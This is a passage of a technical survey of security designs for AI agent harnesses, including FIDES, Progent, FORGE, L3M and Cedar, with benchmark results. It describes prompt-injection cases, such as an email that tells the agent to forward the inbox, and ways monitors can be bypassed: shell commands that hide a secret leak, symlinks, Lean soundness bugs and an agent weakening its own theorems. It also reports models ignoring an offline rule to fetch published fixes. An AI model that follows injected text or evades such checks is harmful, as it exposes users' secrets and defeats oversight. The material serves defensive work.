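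Costa and colleagues assume that the models are trusted, but these two rules don't require that much trust. The harness computes the labels regardless of what the model writes, so a faulty model can't relabel a secret as public. But if every label in its prompt were "trusted", the model could still request a payment that nobody wanted, and FIDES would allow it. Most users want the agent to do only what they asked, and the models are in the TCB for that policy.

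The assumption about tool descriptions is more worrying. FIDES gives the list of tools the most trusted label, but the descriptions in it often come from a tool server that a stranger wrote. An instruction hidden in a description would influence the model without changing any label.

The secrecy rule is also limited to data that the agent passes on, so an observer could still infer something from which tools the agent calls and in what order. Costa and colleagues accept this because a stricter rule would forbid almost any public action after the agent had read something private. They also treat prompts to the model as harmless. The developer's secrecy policy forbids sending private files to the model provider, so FIDES would need a further check before each prompt, which its labels could support.

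### Rules that a language model helps to write

FIDES needs someone to label the data in advance. Progent avoids this by checking only the name and arguments of each tool call. It applies the rules that forbid calls first, then the rules that allow them, and blocks any call that matches no rule. Since no one can write these rules for every request, a language model drafts the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

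In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user tells the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted to Slack, so the policy-writing model proposes to allow reading emails and posting to Slack. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, and the policy-writing model might propose to allow that too.

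Let *A*(*P*) be the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows. Progent adopts a new policy *P*′ automatically only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical formulas can be true, makes this comparison. If *P*′ allows anything new, the change needs approval. In the example, the useful change and the harmful one both came from emails and both allow something new. The solver can't distinguish between them, but neither can take effect without approval.

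Who makes that decision determines which models are in the TCB. If a setting approves every expansion, the policy-writing model is in the TCB, and an injection can reach it. If a setting refuses every expansion, the model that drafts the first policy is still in the TCB, although it sees only the user's request and the list of tools. The trust moves to a person only when that person reviews the first policy and every expansion. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, only 6% of proposed updates were expansions, so the reviewer would have the first policy for each task and few expansions to check.

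*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on correct and complete hand-written policies, and that hostile tool results may lead its update step to relax the rules. The solver's comparison answers the second objection if someone reviews the expansions. The first objection still stands even if a language model drafts the policy, because the model might also make mistakes.

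Progent checks tool calls with the jsonschema library and compares policies with the Z3 solver, so it also depends on both interpreting text patterns the same way. If they differed, Z3 could classify a policy change as a narrowing even though jsonschema would then allow new calls. No such parser differential between these two parts of the TCB is known, but a reviewer would have to examine the translation between them.

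FORGE's rules can take an agent's whole history into account. Its instrumentation records each message, tool call and result, and draws a link wherever one may have influenced another. The rules are in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from known ones. One of them blocks an action *a* as follows:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

This policy blocks any message to an outsider if both untrusted text and a secret may have influenced it, but allows the message if only one of them may have. Datalog rules always produce an answer in finite time, and the median check took less than a millisecond in one set of tests.

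A rule like this could have caught the leak in the developer's original setup. If the agent had read the stranger's comment and then opened `.env` with a file-reading tool, the push would have depended on both, and FORGE would have blocked it. But if the model had used the shell to copy `.env` into a test file, the graph would have contained only a shell command and an empty result, because the command prints nothing. FORGE would then have allowed the push unless some code detected that the command touched a secret.

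Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee depends on a condition that is not met here: the monitor must intercept every relevant action, and the facts given to the rules must describe events accurately. Meeting this condition takes a few lines of code for a narrow file-reading tool, but a shell requires a program that can interpret shell commands.

FORGE's instrumentation also hooks function calls inside the agent's framework. Any package in that process could tamper with the instrumentation (see the section on dependencies), so the framework and its packages belong on the list of trusted components unless the process cannot act without the monitor. FORGE can enforce this for web requests by having the monitor add the credential outside the process after it approves the request.

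Palumbo and colleagues assume that the policy represents what the user wants, and they acknowledge that this is hard to achieve. A language model can translate written instructions into Datalog, but it may omit a clause or invent a rule, so they recommend checking that every requirement has a rule and that every rule comes from a requirement. Rules may call outside functions, including classifiers, and any function whose output can change a verdict is part of the TCB.

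### Gates and agent operating systems

Trinity declares five trusted parts. Its model never issues tool calls directly. Instead, it proposes an action from a finite set, such as "read document" or "send email", and a gate that contains no language model allows or denies it. An adapter turns allowed actions into real calls. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* includes a theorem that no model output can cause a denied action. The theorem assumes that the gate is correct and that every action passes through it, so it nearly restates its assumptions. Most of the difficulty is in making actual code satisfy them.

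Trinity's sample rules show how easily a policy can miss something. One requires the user's confirmation for access to confidential files if the most recent input was untrusted. But injected text stays in the conversation, so a stranger's instruction could still take effect once the agent has read a harmless trusted file and the rule no longer applies. Trinity's sample labels also form a single scale from untrusted to confidential, so when the agent combines a stranger's web page with a confidential file, the result is labeled confidential and the label doesn't record the stranger's influence. FIDES avoids this by tracking trust and secrecy separately. Trinity's examples are illustrations in a proposal and would be easy to fix, but a correct gate would have enforced them despite these flaws.

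The proposal sets targets for judging any working version: no forbidden tool calls on injection benchmarks, fewer than 5% of legitimate actions blocked, less than a 10% loss in task success, and a median delay under 50 milliseconds per decision.

Agents in Agent libOS can write new tools, load packages of instructions and start other agents, so the list of things the model can request keeps growing. Zhang's central rule is that a longer list must not bring more authority over existing resources. An operation needs a capability token, an unforgeable record of what the agent may do to which resource. The operation must also stay within the current task's limits, satisfy the policy or get a person's approval, and fit the budget.

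All of these conditions must hold at once. A person's approval can't make up for a missing token, so a tired user who approves everything can do less damage than in a design where approval is enough. Zhang also treats the model provider as a recipient of data, so before sending a prompt, the runtime compares the labels of its contents with the provider's clearance. This matches the developer's secrecy policy better than FIDES does.

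Zhang's unusually frank list includes the person who approves requests and, if the user turns on the graphical interface, all of that interface's dependencies. But it omits at least one component that meets the membership test. Tools that the model writes run under Deno, a program for running JavaScript and TypeScript that is supposed to keep them away from the host. A flaw in Deno could let the model's code escape every other check. Zhang says elsewhere that this arrangement is not a proven sandbox, so the gap is more in the list than in Zhang's understanding.

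Zhang tested the full runtime on 33 tasks and found no unauthorised effects and no wrongful refusals (0 out of 119 for each). Tests with a real model covered only 42 runs. Zhang says these results are specific to the tested configuration and are not general rates.

*AgentKernel* has the widest scope. It covers the agent's identity, inputs, memory and actions, and connects to the agent through only three adapters, for the model, the tools and storage. A narrow connection is easier to review, but *AgentKernel* states that this doesn't make the TCB small. The TCB still includes a remote registry, the local kernel and the logic of all four parts. That logic includes the two language-model classifiers mentioned earlier, one for incoming text and one for doubtful actions, although the formal list of trusted components doesn't name them.

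Its treatment of policy mistakes is the most distinctive part. The permissions that apply are those in

*S*_developer ∩ *S*_operator ∩ *S*_context,

where the three sets are what the agent's developer declared, what the operator granted and what the current situation allows. If a careless operator grants everything, the developer's limit still holds. This helps with a customer-service agent that has four operations. It helps much less with a coding agent, because its developer has to declare a shell.

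AgentKernel departs from FIDES's cautious rule when it labels memories. Under that rule, if a conversation contains a private email and a stranger's web page, every memory from it is marked both secret and untrusted. AgentKernel instead tries to identify the passages that support each memory and to label it by those alone. AgentKernel acknowledges that an attacker could blur the boundaries between passages and get a label that is too weak, and it relies on a later check of the agent's actions to limit the damage. The component that matches memories to passages is therefore in the TCB for any policy about what the agent remembers.

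That later check uses eBPF, a way to run small programs inside the Linux kernel, to stop a tool from opening files or connections outside its permitted set. The declared TCB includes only the kernel's eBPF subsystem. But no barrier separates eBPF from the rest of the kernel, so a flaw elsewhere in the kernel could disable it. The threat model excludes a compromised kernel, so the design in effect trusts all of it. The remote registry adds a dependency that the developer's laptop didn't have before, and anyone who stole the registry's signing key could forge any agent's identity.

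### What the AgentDojo results measure

Three of the working systems have results on AgentDojo. The FIDES figures for completed tasks are unweighted averages of the four environments.

| System | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Tasks completed without it, no attack | Tasks completed with it, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | 152 attacks | 0 attacks | 84% | 50% |
| Progent | 39.9% | 1.0% | Not stated as a number | Roughly unchanged |
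| FORGE | 14.1% | 0.9% | 83.7% | 62.5% |

The rows aren't directly comparable. Palumbo and colleagues started from an agent that already repeated the user's request after each step, a simple defence that lowers the first figure. Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o for these results, as did Costa and colleagues, but their set-ups differed.

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent subject to the same policy checks, which completes only about 42%. The completion rate for FIDES is about 34 percentage points lower than for an agent without any defence. Some of that loss is intended, because many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. The rest comes largely from the model misusing variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead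 of 41%, so newer models may narrow the gap further.

The zero means that no attack violated the policy, though some attacker requests still went through. AgentDojo counted three successful attacks against FIDES with its checks on. The researchers reviewed such cases by hand and excluded them because the policy had blocked the action, permitted it or didn't cover it. For instance, the policy allowed some Slack messages that an attacker had requested.

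When FIDES was tested, the researchers labelled a type of data as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. This gave FIDES a complete list of the places where attacks would appear, which a company would not have. If a company labels a field as trusted and an attacker finds a way to write there, FIDES will let the attack through while working as designed.

The Progent result depends on the language model more than the design suggests. In the main test, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion of the policy automatically, to represent a careless user, so the solver could classify changes but not stop them. The drop in attack success to 1.0% therefore reflects how well GPT-4o wrote and updated the rules. Without updates, the first policy reduced attack success to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. With automatic approval,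 Progent performs very well against the benchmark's attacks, but it offers no guarantee against an attacker who writes injections for the policy-writing model.

Palumbo and colleagues tested two policies on the same enforcement code, which separates the effect of the policy from the effect of the mechanism. Under a stricter policy based on information-flow control, the agent completed 33.2% of the tasks when there was no attack. The policy that uses the graph of influences, which produced the 62.5% in the table, let about the same share of attacks succeed. More than half of the useful work that the stricter policy blocked therefore did not need to be blocked, at least for the attacks in this benchmark.

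## Machine-checked proofs about policy engines and harnesses

Progent and FORGE stopped nearly all the attacks in one benchmark, AgentDojo, but those results can't rule out other attacks that would work. Anderson's third requirement for a reference monitor was an analysis that covers every case, and a machine-checked proof can provide one for a small enough piece of code.

To produce a machine-checked proof, a programmer defines the code's behaviour in a formal language, states a property, and proves it in steps that a program can check. In Lean, a programming language that also supports proofs, the program that checks them is called the kernel. Suppose the property is that a gate refuses every request that a rule forbids. A reviewer with a checked proof needs to read only the statement of the property and the definitions it uses, instead of reading the gate's code and trying to think of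 every possible request. She can skip the proof, which is often longer than the code.

The proof checker's kernel verifies that the property follows from the definitions. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) distinguishes this from whether a deployed system matches the definitions, which requires further assumptions. For example, Trinity's theorem assumes that every action passes through its gate.

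### Bugs in the proof checker

The kernel becomes part of the TCB, so its bugs matter. Lean (2026) describes it as small and lists several independent kernels that can recheck the same proof. But in July 2026 Lean's developers fixed two soundness bugs, which let the kernel accept a proof of a false statement.

Patrick Hulin found the first with help from the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's release notes. The second was more serious because it also worked against the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs. Openwall (2026) reports that a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, appeared on 25 July. Lean's kernel and an independent one called nanoda both accepted it. nanoda did not have the same bug, but one proof can exploit different bugs in two checkers, according to Lean's notes on the fix. Lean's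 creator, Leo de Moura, expects more cases because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

Both bugs require a malicious metaprogram, code that runs while Lean processes a file and can construct proofs. An honest programmer is unlikely to trigger them by accident. They are a greater concern when an untrusted model writes the proofs.

### Cedar's model and its production code

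Cedar is an open-source language for access rules, developed by Amazon Web Services (AWS). *Cedar* (2024) explains that developers write the rules separately from the application's code, and the application asks Cedar's engine to decide each request. A policy permits or forbids an action by a principal (whoever is asking) on a resource, and may add conditions. Let *P*(*q*) be the set of permit policies that a request *q* satisfies and *F*(*q*) the set of forbid policies that it satisfies. The engine allows *q* exactly when

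*P*(*q*) ≠ ∅ and *F*(*q*) = ∅.

Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, describe writing the main parts of Cedar twice. The Lean version is a simple model that serves as the specification. The version that applications use is in Rust, a mainstream programming language, and includes optimisations and error messages. The researchers proved seven properties of the model, which together say the following:

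- If a request satisfies any forbid policy, the engine denies it.
- If a request satisfies no permit policy, the engine denies it, so every allowed request satisfies at least one.
- The order of the policies and any duplicates make no difference.
- To save time, the engine can evaluate only the policies relevant to a request and still reach the same decision.
- If Cedar's validator accepts a policy, evaluating that policy never causes a type error, such as comparing a name with a number. The validator checks policies against a schema that describes the application's data.
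- Every function in the model finishes.

The model is about a tenth the size of the production code:

| Component | Lean model (lines) | Lean proofs (lines) | Rust production code (lines) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets and maps | 244 | 681 | Not applicable |
| Parser | None | None | 4,114 |
| Evaluator and authorizer | 897 | 347 | 4,877 |
| Validator | 532 | 4,686 | 6,702 |
| Total | 1,673 | 5,714 | 15,693 |

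A reviewer can therefore learn how Cedar decides requests by reading about 1,100 lines. But the proofs apply to the formal model, while applications use the Rust engine. To check whether the two agree, the researchers use differential random testing, in which a program generates policies, data and requests, sends them to both and compares the answers. Each test runs for six hours a day, and most try millions of inputs.

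Useful inputs are hard to generate because purely random policies mostly refer to data that doesn't exist, so they test little except the error handling. The generator therefore creates a schema first, then data that fits it, then policies about that data. Even so, 35.5% of the conditions in a typical run were just "true" or "false", and the researchers had to add another generator that produces more varied expressions.

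Writing the proofs exposed four bugs in the validator, one of which made it run forever on certain inputs. Random testing found 21 more. In one case, the Rust code accepted octal (base-8) numbers in internet addresses, but the formal model did not. Some programs read `010` as eight and others as ten, so a rule about permitted addresses could have matched the wrong machine. In another case, the bug was in the formal model, which rejected a valid address.

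The researchers also list nine bugs that the testing missed. The most worrying was in the Rust code for `in`, the operator that checks whether a user belongs to a group. The random inputs never triggered it, and proofs about the model could not have revealed it. Two others involved malformed policies, which the generators could not produce.

Cedar's assurance is therefore weaker than that of seL4, whose proof covers the kernel's C code itself, but it is unusually strong for a policy engine in everyday use. AWS doesn't release a new version until the model, proofs and tests are up to date. A bug in one proof checker is also unlikely to have let a false proof about Cedar through, because Lean's *Test "cedar"* lists at least six other checkers that accept the same proofs.

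### Cedar as a gate for agents' tools

AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (March 2026) announced that customers could use Cedar to control agents' tool calls. A gateway between the agent and its remote tools uses Cedar to check each call before passing it on. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the usual reason for putting the check there, that the model is untrusted.

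A Cedar policy for a shop's agent might permit a bulk discount only for Platinum customers who order at least 50 items. The customer's tier comes from the login system, so the model can't change it, but the quantity comes from the model's tool call and could be wrong. Cedar can limit the quantity, but the tool still has to confirm that it matches the real order. When the agent requests a list of tools, the gateway leaves out any that the policies would always refuse.

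Cedar's proofs don't cover the gateway, the login system or the code that turns a tool call into a Cedar request, though all three are in the TCB. The gateway checks only the calls that pass through it, so a coding agent with a shell and an open network connection could contact a service directly. Classmethod's *[Update] Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy now supports Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2026) reports that since June the policies can also work with Guardrails, AWS's separate content filters, which Cedar's proofs don't cover either.

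### A correct engine with the wrong rule

AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* contains a small example of a rule that differs from its author's stated intention. The requirement is that only John may process refunds, up to "$500 or less". In shortened form, the policy reads:

```
permit(principal, action == Action::"process_refund", resource)
when {
  principal.getTag("username") == "John" &&
  context.input.amount < 500
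};
```

If John's agent requests a refund of exactly $500, Cedar refuses it because the policy uses `<` where the requirement needed `<=`. The engine evaluated the policy correctly, and all seven proved properties hold.

That mistake only inconveniences a customer, but a similar one can permit harm. Suppose the developer in the running example wants her agent to push only to new branches, and writes a rule that allows any branch not named `main`. That rule would also let the agent overwrite an existing release branch. To enforce what she meant, Cedar would need a list of existing branches from a trusted component.

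An edit to a rule can also permit more than it appears to. In an example from AWS, a policy allows a discount on orders of at least 50 items unless the order contains a limited-edition product. An editor adds a condition that limits the exception to orders of more than 200 items. The longer rule looks stricter, but it allows the discount on an order of 73 limited-edition items, which the old rule excluded.

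Cedar Analysis, AWS's open-source set of tools, can detect this change. As in Progent, a solver determines whether the new version allows any request that the old one refused. The tools can also find a policy that allows every request, or one that can never allow any, for example because it requires a customer to be in the Gold and Platinum tiers at once.

*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) proves five analyses of this kind correct, assuming the solver works. The supporting framework took more than 21,000 lines of proof for about 2,200 lines of model. As with the engine, the production service is a Rust version, which its developers test daily against the Lean model. In a trial on eight example applications published by Cedar's developers, the analyses found possible mistakes in three. These were redundant policies and policies overridden by others, which aren't necessarily security holes.

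None of these tools can detect that `< 500` is wrong, because it is a sensible rule. The solver would need a second statement of the requirement to compare the rule with, such as "John may refund exactly $500". If the author also writes that statement, she may repeat the misunderstanding. The problem remains when a language model drafts the policy, as AgentCore allows. Cedar Analysis then checks the draft for logical errors, but a person still has to decide whether it matches what the company wants.

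Cedar's treatment of errors creates another trap. If evaluating a policy causes an error, the engine ignores that policy. For a permit policy this is safe. But if a forbid policy misspells the name of a field, the engine skips the prohibition, and a permit policy may let the request through. The theorem that forbid policies always win is still true, because it applies only to policies that the request *satisfies*. The validator catches such a misspelling, but only if someone runs it and the requests match the schema. (AgentCore runs it on the policies that its language model drafts.)

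### One grant in L3M, from the developer to git

Cedar decides whether a tool call may proceed, but other code has to request that decision and enforce it. L3M, which Eisenach and colleagues at Amazon published in September 2026, extends the proofs to some of that code. They wrote the harness in Lean 4, so their theorems apply to checks in the program that runs, whereas Cedar's proofs apply to a separate model of Cedar.

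Suppose the developer runs her coding agent on L3M and the model requests a push.

1. The grant. She writes a root grant, a record with a separate field for each kind of authority. It gives the agent her project folder and lets it push to one repository, with no general network access and no shell. L3M keeps the grant where the agent can't write.

2. Capability tokens. When the agent starts, L3M creates a token for each authority in the grant. The Git token lists the branches the agent may write and the repositories it may push to. L3M creates no network token in this session.

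3. Effect classes. A tool in L3M can't call the operating system directly. It has to use effect classes, which are groups of operations such as pushing with git or fetching a web page, and each operation takes a token as an argument. L3M offers the model only those tools whose effect classes its tokens cover. The web-fetching tool is therefore missing from the model's list.

4. The tool call. The model requests the push, and the tool passes the Git token along with the request. If an injected comment had made the model name another repository, the token would still list only hers.

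5. The second check. A module called a provider, which has nothing to do with the model provider, connects each effect class to the operating system. It compares the request with the token again before it starts git. L3M can start only programs on a fixed list.

All of this depends on code being unable to make its own tokens. A much simplified token for pushing might look like this in Lean:

```
structure PushToken where
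  private mk ::
  repository : String
  branchPrefix : String
```

`private` means that only the module containing this definition can create a `PushToken`, so the harness doesn't compile if a tool elsewhere tries to create one. Lean has less obvious ways to create a value, so every build also runs a checker called the sealing linter. It examines the code after Lean has expanded all abbreviations, so renaming a function can't hide a call to it. The linter rejects forged tokens, as well as file writes and process starts outside a short list of modules.

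In a Python harness, any package can read `.env` and open a network connection. In L3M, a module outside the short list can do neither, even though it runs in the same process. This depends on the compiler and the linter working correctly. Eisenach and colleagues state that the build enforces the rule against forged tokens but that no theorem proves it.

The model can also write new tools, for example one that counts the "to do" comments in a project. Lean can run code while it processes a file, so L3M first checks that the new tool has a restricted form. It then checks that the tool uses only its declared effect classes and a vocabulary that can't create tokens. The tool runs with tokens the agent already holds, so it can save the model work but can't reach anything the agent couldn't already reach. Agent libOS has the same aim but relies on checks while the tool runs.

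### Three theorems about L3M's checks

One theorem states that a file tool can't name a path that climbs out of the agent's permitted folders. If the model asks to write to `../../.ssh/authorized_keys`, which would give a stranger access to the machine, L3M can't represent the request as a valid path. The theorem covers only the text of the path, so a symbolic link inside the permitted folders could still lead outside them, as one did in the MCP filesystem server. L3M therefore checks for links when it opens a file, and that protection also depends on the file system. Reading through an existing hard link, which gives a file a second name, is outside the threat model.

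Another theorem concerns agents that start other agents. When a parent agent creates a child, the child's authority can't exceed the parent's. If the developer's agent has no shell, it can't create a helper that has one. L3M refuses a request for wider authority outright. In longer chains, Eisenach and colleagues proved that descendants don't always stay within the first agent's stored grant, because a child also receives access to its parent's own branches, which the parent's grant doesn't list. Their theorem for these chains allows for such additions, but it doesn't apply after a person has issued a new grant further down the tree.

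The theorem about review applies under L3M's default setting. If a tool's effects can't be undone and no token restricts their reach, every call to that tool goes to review. A push can't be undone either, but the Git token restricts where the agent can push, so the agent may push without review.

A second language model, usually a smaller one, reviews the call and the agent's reason for it. If it objects, the agent can withdraw the call, choose another method or defend its choice. A person decides only if the two models still disagree. If nobody is present, L3M rejects the call by default, though the user can set it to approve such calls. The theorem guarantees that the review happens, but not that the reviewer's judgement is good. Eisenach and colleagues treat review as an additional defence and rely on the tokens as the security boundary.

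### What L3M trusts and does not prove

Eisenach and colleagues list the parts they trust:

- Lean's kernel and compiler
- six small C files that make the system calls
- the Linux kernel
- git and three other programs that the harness starts
- a fixed set of certificates for recognising websites
- the model provider's programming interface
- the person who writes the root grant and answers review questions
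- L3M's own settings and its record of grants.

Elsewhere they also list the provider modules and the part of Lean that processes a new tool's source code. The linter and the checks on new tools belong on the list too, because they stand between model-written code and the tokens.

The person's choices matter as much as the code. If she gives one agent both private source code and access to every website, L3M doesn't prevent it. She may also give the agent a shell with no sandbox, which the argument for confinement doesn't cover. She also chooses how much L3M reviews, and can turn review off.

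The trusted C code deserves attention because the proofs don't cover it. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes random tests on a compression program that had been proved correct in Lean. The tests uncovered a memory error in Lean's runtime, which every compiled Lean program needs. Lean's developers fixed it in April 2026, before the version that L3M uses, 4.32.0. That version still predates the fixes for both July kernel bugs, and it contains a string-handling bug outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how that bug made Lean mark a nonsensical proof as checked. None of these bugs shows that a theorem about L3M is false.

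L3M's most important limit is that it has no theorem about the safety of a whole session. Each theorem covers one check, and Eisenach and colleagues argue without proof that the checks work together. For example, every step in leaking a password from `.env` through a test file can pass its own check. Eisenach and colleagues have designed a limit on how much secret information can leave, but they haven't built it. They also don't claim that the model's actions are sensible, that its code is correct or that malicious Lean code is harmless while L3M loads it.

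*PerMIT* proves a property of whole runs. In every run, under any attack in its threat model, the user either typed each value that reaches a sensitive tool or approved it for that tool. But the theorem covers only a narrow memory interface, and it assumes that the system labels the source of each value correctly and shows the user exactly what she is approving. *PerMIT* therefore proves more about whole runs than L3M does, but L3M's theorems are closer to the code that runs. Eisenach and colleagues name LLMbda as the closest work to their own on proofs about running code. LLMbda's designers proved a property of how information flows through an agent, and they run the verified interpreter as the harness. However, they model the tools inside the program, whereas L3M's tools act on real files and repositories.

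L3M's source code is a Lean project, so someone could ask an agent to improve it. If the agent's change breaks a theorem, the harness no longer builds. But the agent could weaken the theorem or add an assumption, and the build would succeed. Eisenach and colleagues therefore recommend that someone other than the agent hold the theorems and judge each change against them.

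## Benchmark experiments on small and restricted harnesses

L3M's theorems limit what an agent can do, but don't show how much useful work it can still do. Eisenach and colleagues measured this with a benchmark. To interpret their results, readers need to know how much the choice of harness affects scores in general, and what "minimal" means for a harness.

### Few lines, few tools or little authority

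People call a harness minimal when it has few lines of code, offers the model few tools, or gives the model little authority. A harness with fewer lines is quicker to review. Fewer tools mean fewer kinds of request that need rules, and less authority limits the damage any request can do.

mini-SWE-agent has few lines and only one tool, a shell. The SWE-agent team, which built it, explains that it runs each of the model's commands with `subprocess.run`, a Python function that starts another program. On the developer's laptop, that program has all the authority of her account. If she replaces `subprocess.run` with `docker exec`, the same command runs inside a container and can reach only what the container can. The loop and the tool are the same in both cases. A reviewer who has read every line of mini-SWE-agent therefore still has to examine the sandbox and everything it can reach.

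| Agent | Code | Tools | What a harmful request can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent on the laptop | About 5,000 lines | A shell | Everything the developer's account can reach |
| mini-SWE-agent with a container that has no network or keys | About 5,000 lines | A shell | The files in the container |
| The same, plus the push server | Slightly more | A shell and a push tool | The files in the container and one repository |
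| Claude Code with its shell turned off | About 500,000 lines | Separate tools, such as file reading and editing | Whatever those tools' own checks allow |

Removing code from a harness can give the model more authority. The SWE-agent team suggests that users who want the agent to open a pull request (a proposed change to a project) should tell the model to work out how, instead of writing a tool themselves. This saves code, but it works only if the shell can reach a credential for the hosting site. The push server adds code and a second tool to keep that credential away from the shell.

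### mini-SWE-agent's results

The SWE-agent team wrote mini-SWE-agent in 2025 to find out how simple a coding agent could be and still score close to the best. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and other issues from open-source projects, where hidden tests check each fix. The team reported in its launch post that the agent solved 65% of them with Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic had reported 70% for the same model with a harness it never published.

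A five-point gap between two separately reported scores is weak evidence of a difference. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an experiment in which ten runs of an unchanged agent on this benchmark differed by up to six points.

The mini-SWE-agent team later reported more than 74% with Gemini 3 Pro. The core of the harness was still about 100 lines long, so most of the improvement probably came from the model. SWE-bench's developers chose mini-SWE-agent for a leaderboard that compares models when they have only a shell. Willison points out in his blog that giving every model the same prompt is fair to the models but doesn't measure the quality of different harnesses.

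These scores are now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions and models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that has memorized a fix can produce it with almost any harness, so the benchmark may also understate the differences between harnesses.

mini-SWE-agent itself is still in use. Epoch AI describes DeepSWE, a newer benchmark of 113 long programming tasks written from scratch, on which all current entries use mini-SWE-agent in containers with no internet access. In May 2026, VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reported scores from 70% for GPT-5.5 down to zero for Claude Haiku 4.5. A short loop is evidently enough for a strong model to complete long tasks, but DeepSWE doesn't show whether a larger harness would do better.

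### One model under several harnesses

Liu and Han ran seven models with Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated many of the runs unchanged. They divided SWE-bench Verified into the 45 hardest tasks and 447 others, of which they could score 445. The table shows four of the models, with one number for each run.

| Model and tasks | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
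| Claude Opus 5.5, solved out of 45 | 36, 37, 36 | 37 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, solved out of 45 | 24, 23 | 21, 20 | 27, 27 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, solved out of 45 | 11, 10 | 15, 13 | 11, 11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, share of the larger set | 78.2% | 79.3% | 70.1% |

No harness was best for every model. Claude Code has about a hundred times as much code as mini-SWE-agent, but on the larger set their scores differed by only 0.2 percentage points on average across four models (90% interval −0.9 to +1.2).

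At the median, repeating a run changed the outcome of 13% of the hard tasks, and switching to another harness also changed 13%. Switching to another model changed 26%. Most of the changes cancelled out, since some tasks went from fail to pass and others from pass to fail. But with only one run of each harness, it is easy to mistake variation between runs for an effect of the harness.

The harness had a clearer effect on cost. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much per task as OpenCode, without a detectable gain in success. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, while mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. But with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent cost slightly more than Claude Code, because the model took 141 steps instead of 104 and the harness sent a longer history each time.

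On Terminal-Bench, an agent receives an instruction and a container, and tests check the container's final state. Many tasks require running programs, so they depend on the harness in ways that editing a file doesn't. *When Agents Fail: Model or Harness–Who's to Blame?* (2026) tested four models with four harnesses on all 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2, making four attempts at each. Pi had the highest average, 1.3 points above OpenCode, although it has roughly a tenth as much code as Codex. The best harness varied by model. With MiniMax, OpenCode scored 18.0 points higher than DeepAgents.

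*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found smaller differences on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. Across two models and three harnesses, scores differed by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest gap was clearly more than chance. Tokens per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40.

Some of the largest published differences may have little to do with the harness's design. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

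Network access can also distort scores. In Liu and Han's early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models with internet access retrieved the published fix from GitHub in 312 of 439 attempts. Of the scored attempts that retrieved the fix, 96% passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. The researchers discarded these results and enforced the offline rule at the network layer instead of in the prompt, so the model could not ignore it.

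### L3M on Terminal-Bench

Eisenach and colleagues tested L3M on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0.0, with three attempts at each. Every configuration used Claude Opus 5 with the same reasoning effort, output limit and 75-minute deadline. Claude Code ran with its permission checks turned off. One version of L3M had a shell, and a restricted version had only tools whose effects the harness could undo or whose access was limited by a capability token.

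In the table, a task counts as solved if at least one of its three attempts passed. The last three columns are averages over passing attempts.

| Configuration | Tasks solved | Model calls | Tokens, millions | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, permission checks off | 59.5% | 53.0 | 4.43 | 24.6 |
| L3M, shell without review | 41.7% | 53.2 | 7.70 | 25.4 |
| L3M, only undoable or bounded tools | 27.0% | 53.3 | 7.74 | 21.6 |
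| L3M, the same without agent-written tools | 24.3% | 41.5 | 6.17 | 24.5 |
| L3M, reviewed shell, unresolved disputes approved | 40.5% | 100.9 | 12.10 | 30.4 |
| L3M, reviewed shell, unresolved disputes refused | 43.2% | 107.3 | 12.81 | 28.1 |

The restricted version scored 65% as high as the shell version, which Eisenach and colleagues describe as about two thirds, but it passed only 53% as many attempts (18 versus 34). The second figure is lower because the restricted version was also less reliable on the tasks it could solve, passing an average of 1.8 of three attempts, compared with about 2.3 for the shell version. A developer who runs the agent once on each bug would see the larger drop, to 53%.

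*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found a similar pattern when it compared harnesses on AI research tasks. The harness hardly affected a model's best score in three attempts, but it affected the average score more.

These are small numbers of tasks. The score of 27.0% is 10 of 37 tasks, and 24.3% is nine, so the apparent gain of 2.7 points from letting the agent write its own tools is a single task. Liu and Han saw changes of up to three tasks out of 45 when they simply repeated a run. (The 41.7% doesn't match any whole number out of 37. It fits 15 out of 36, so one task may be missing from that configuration.)

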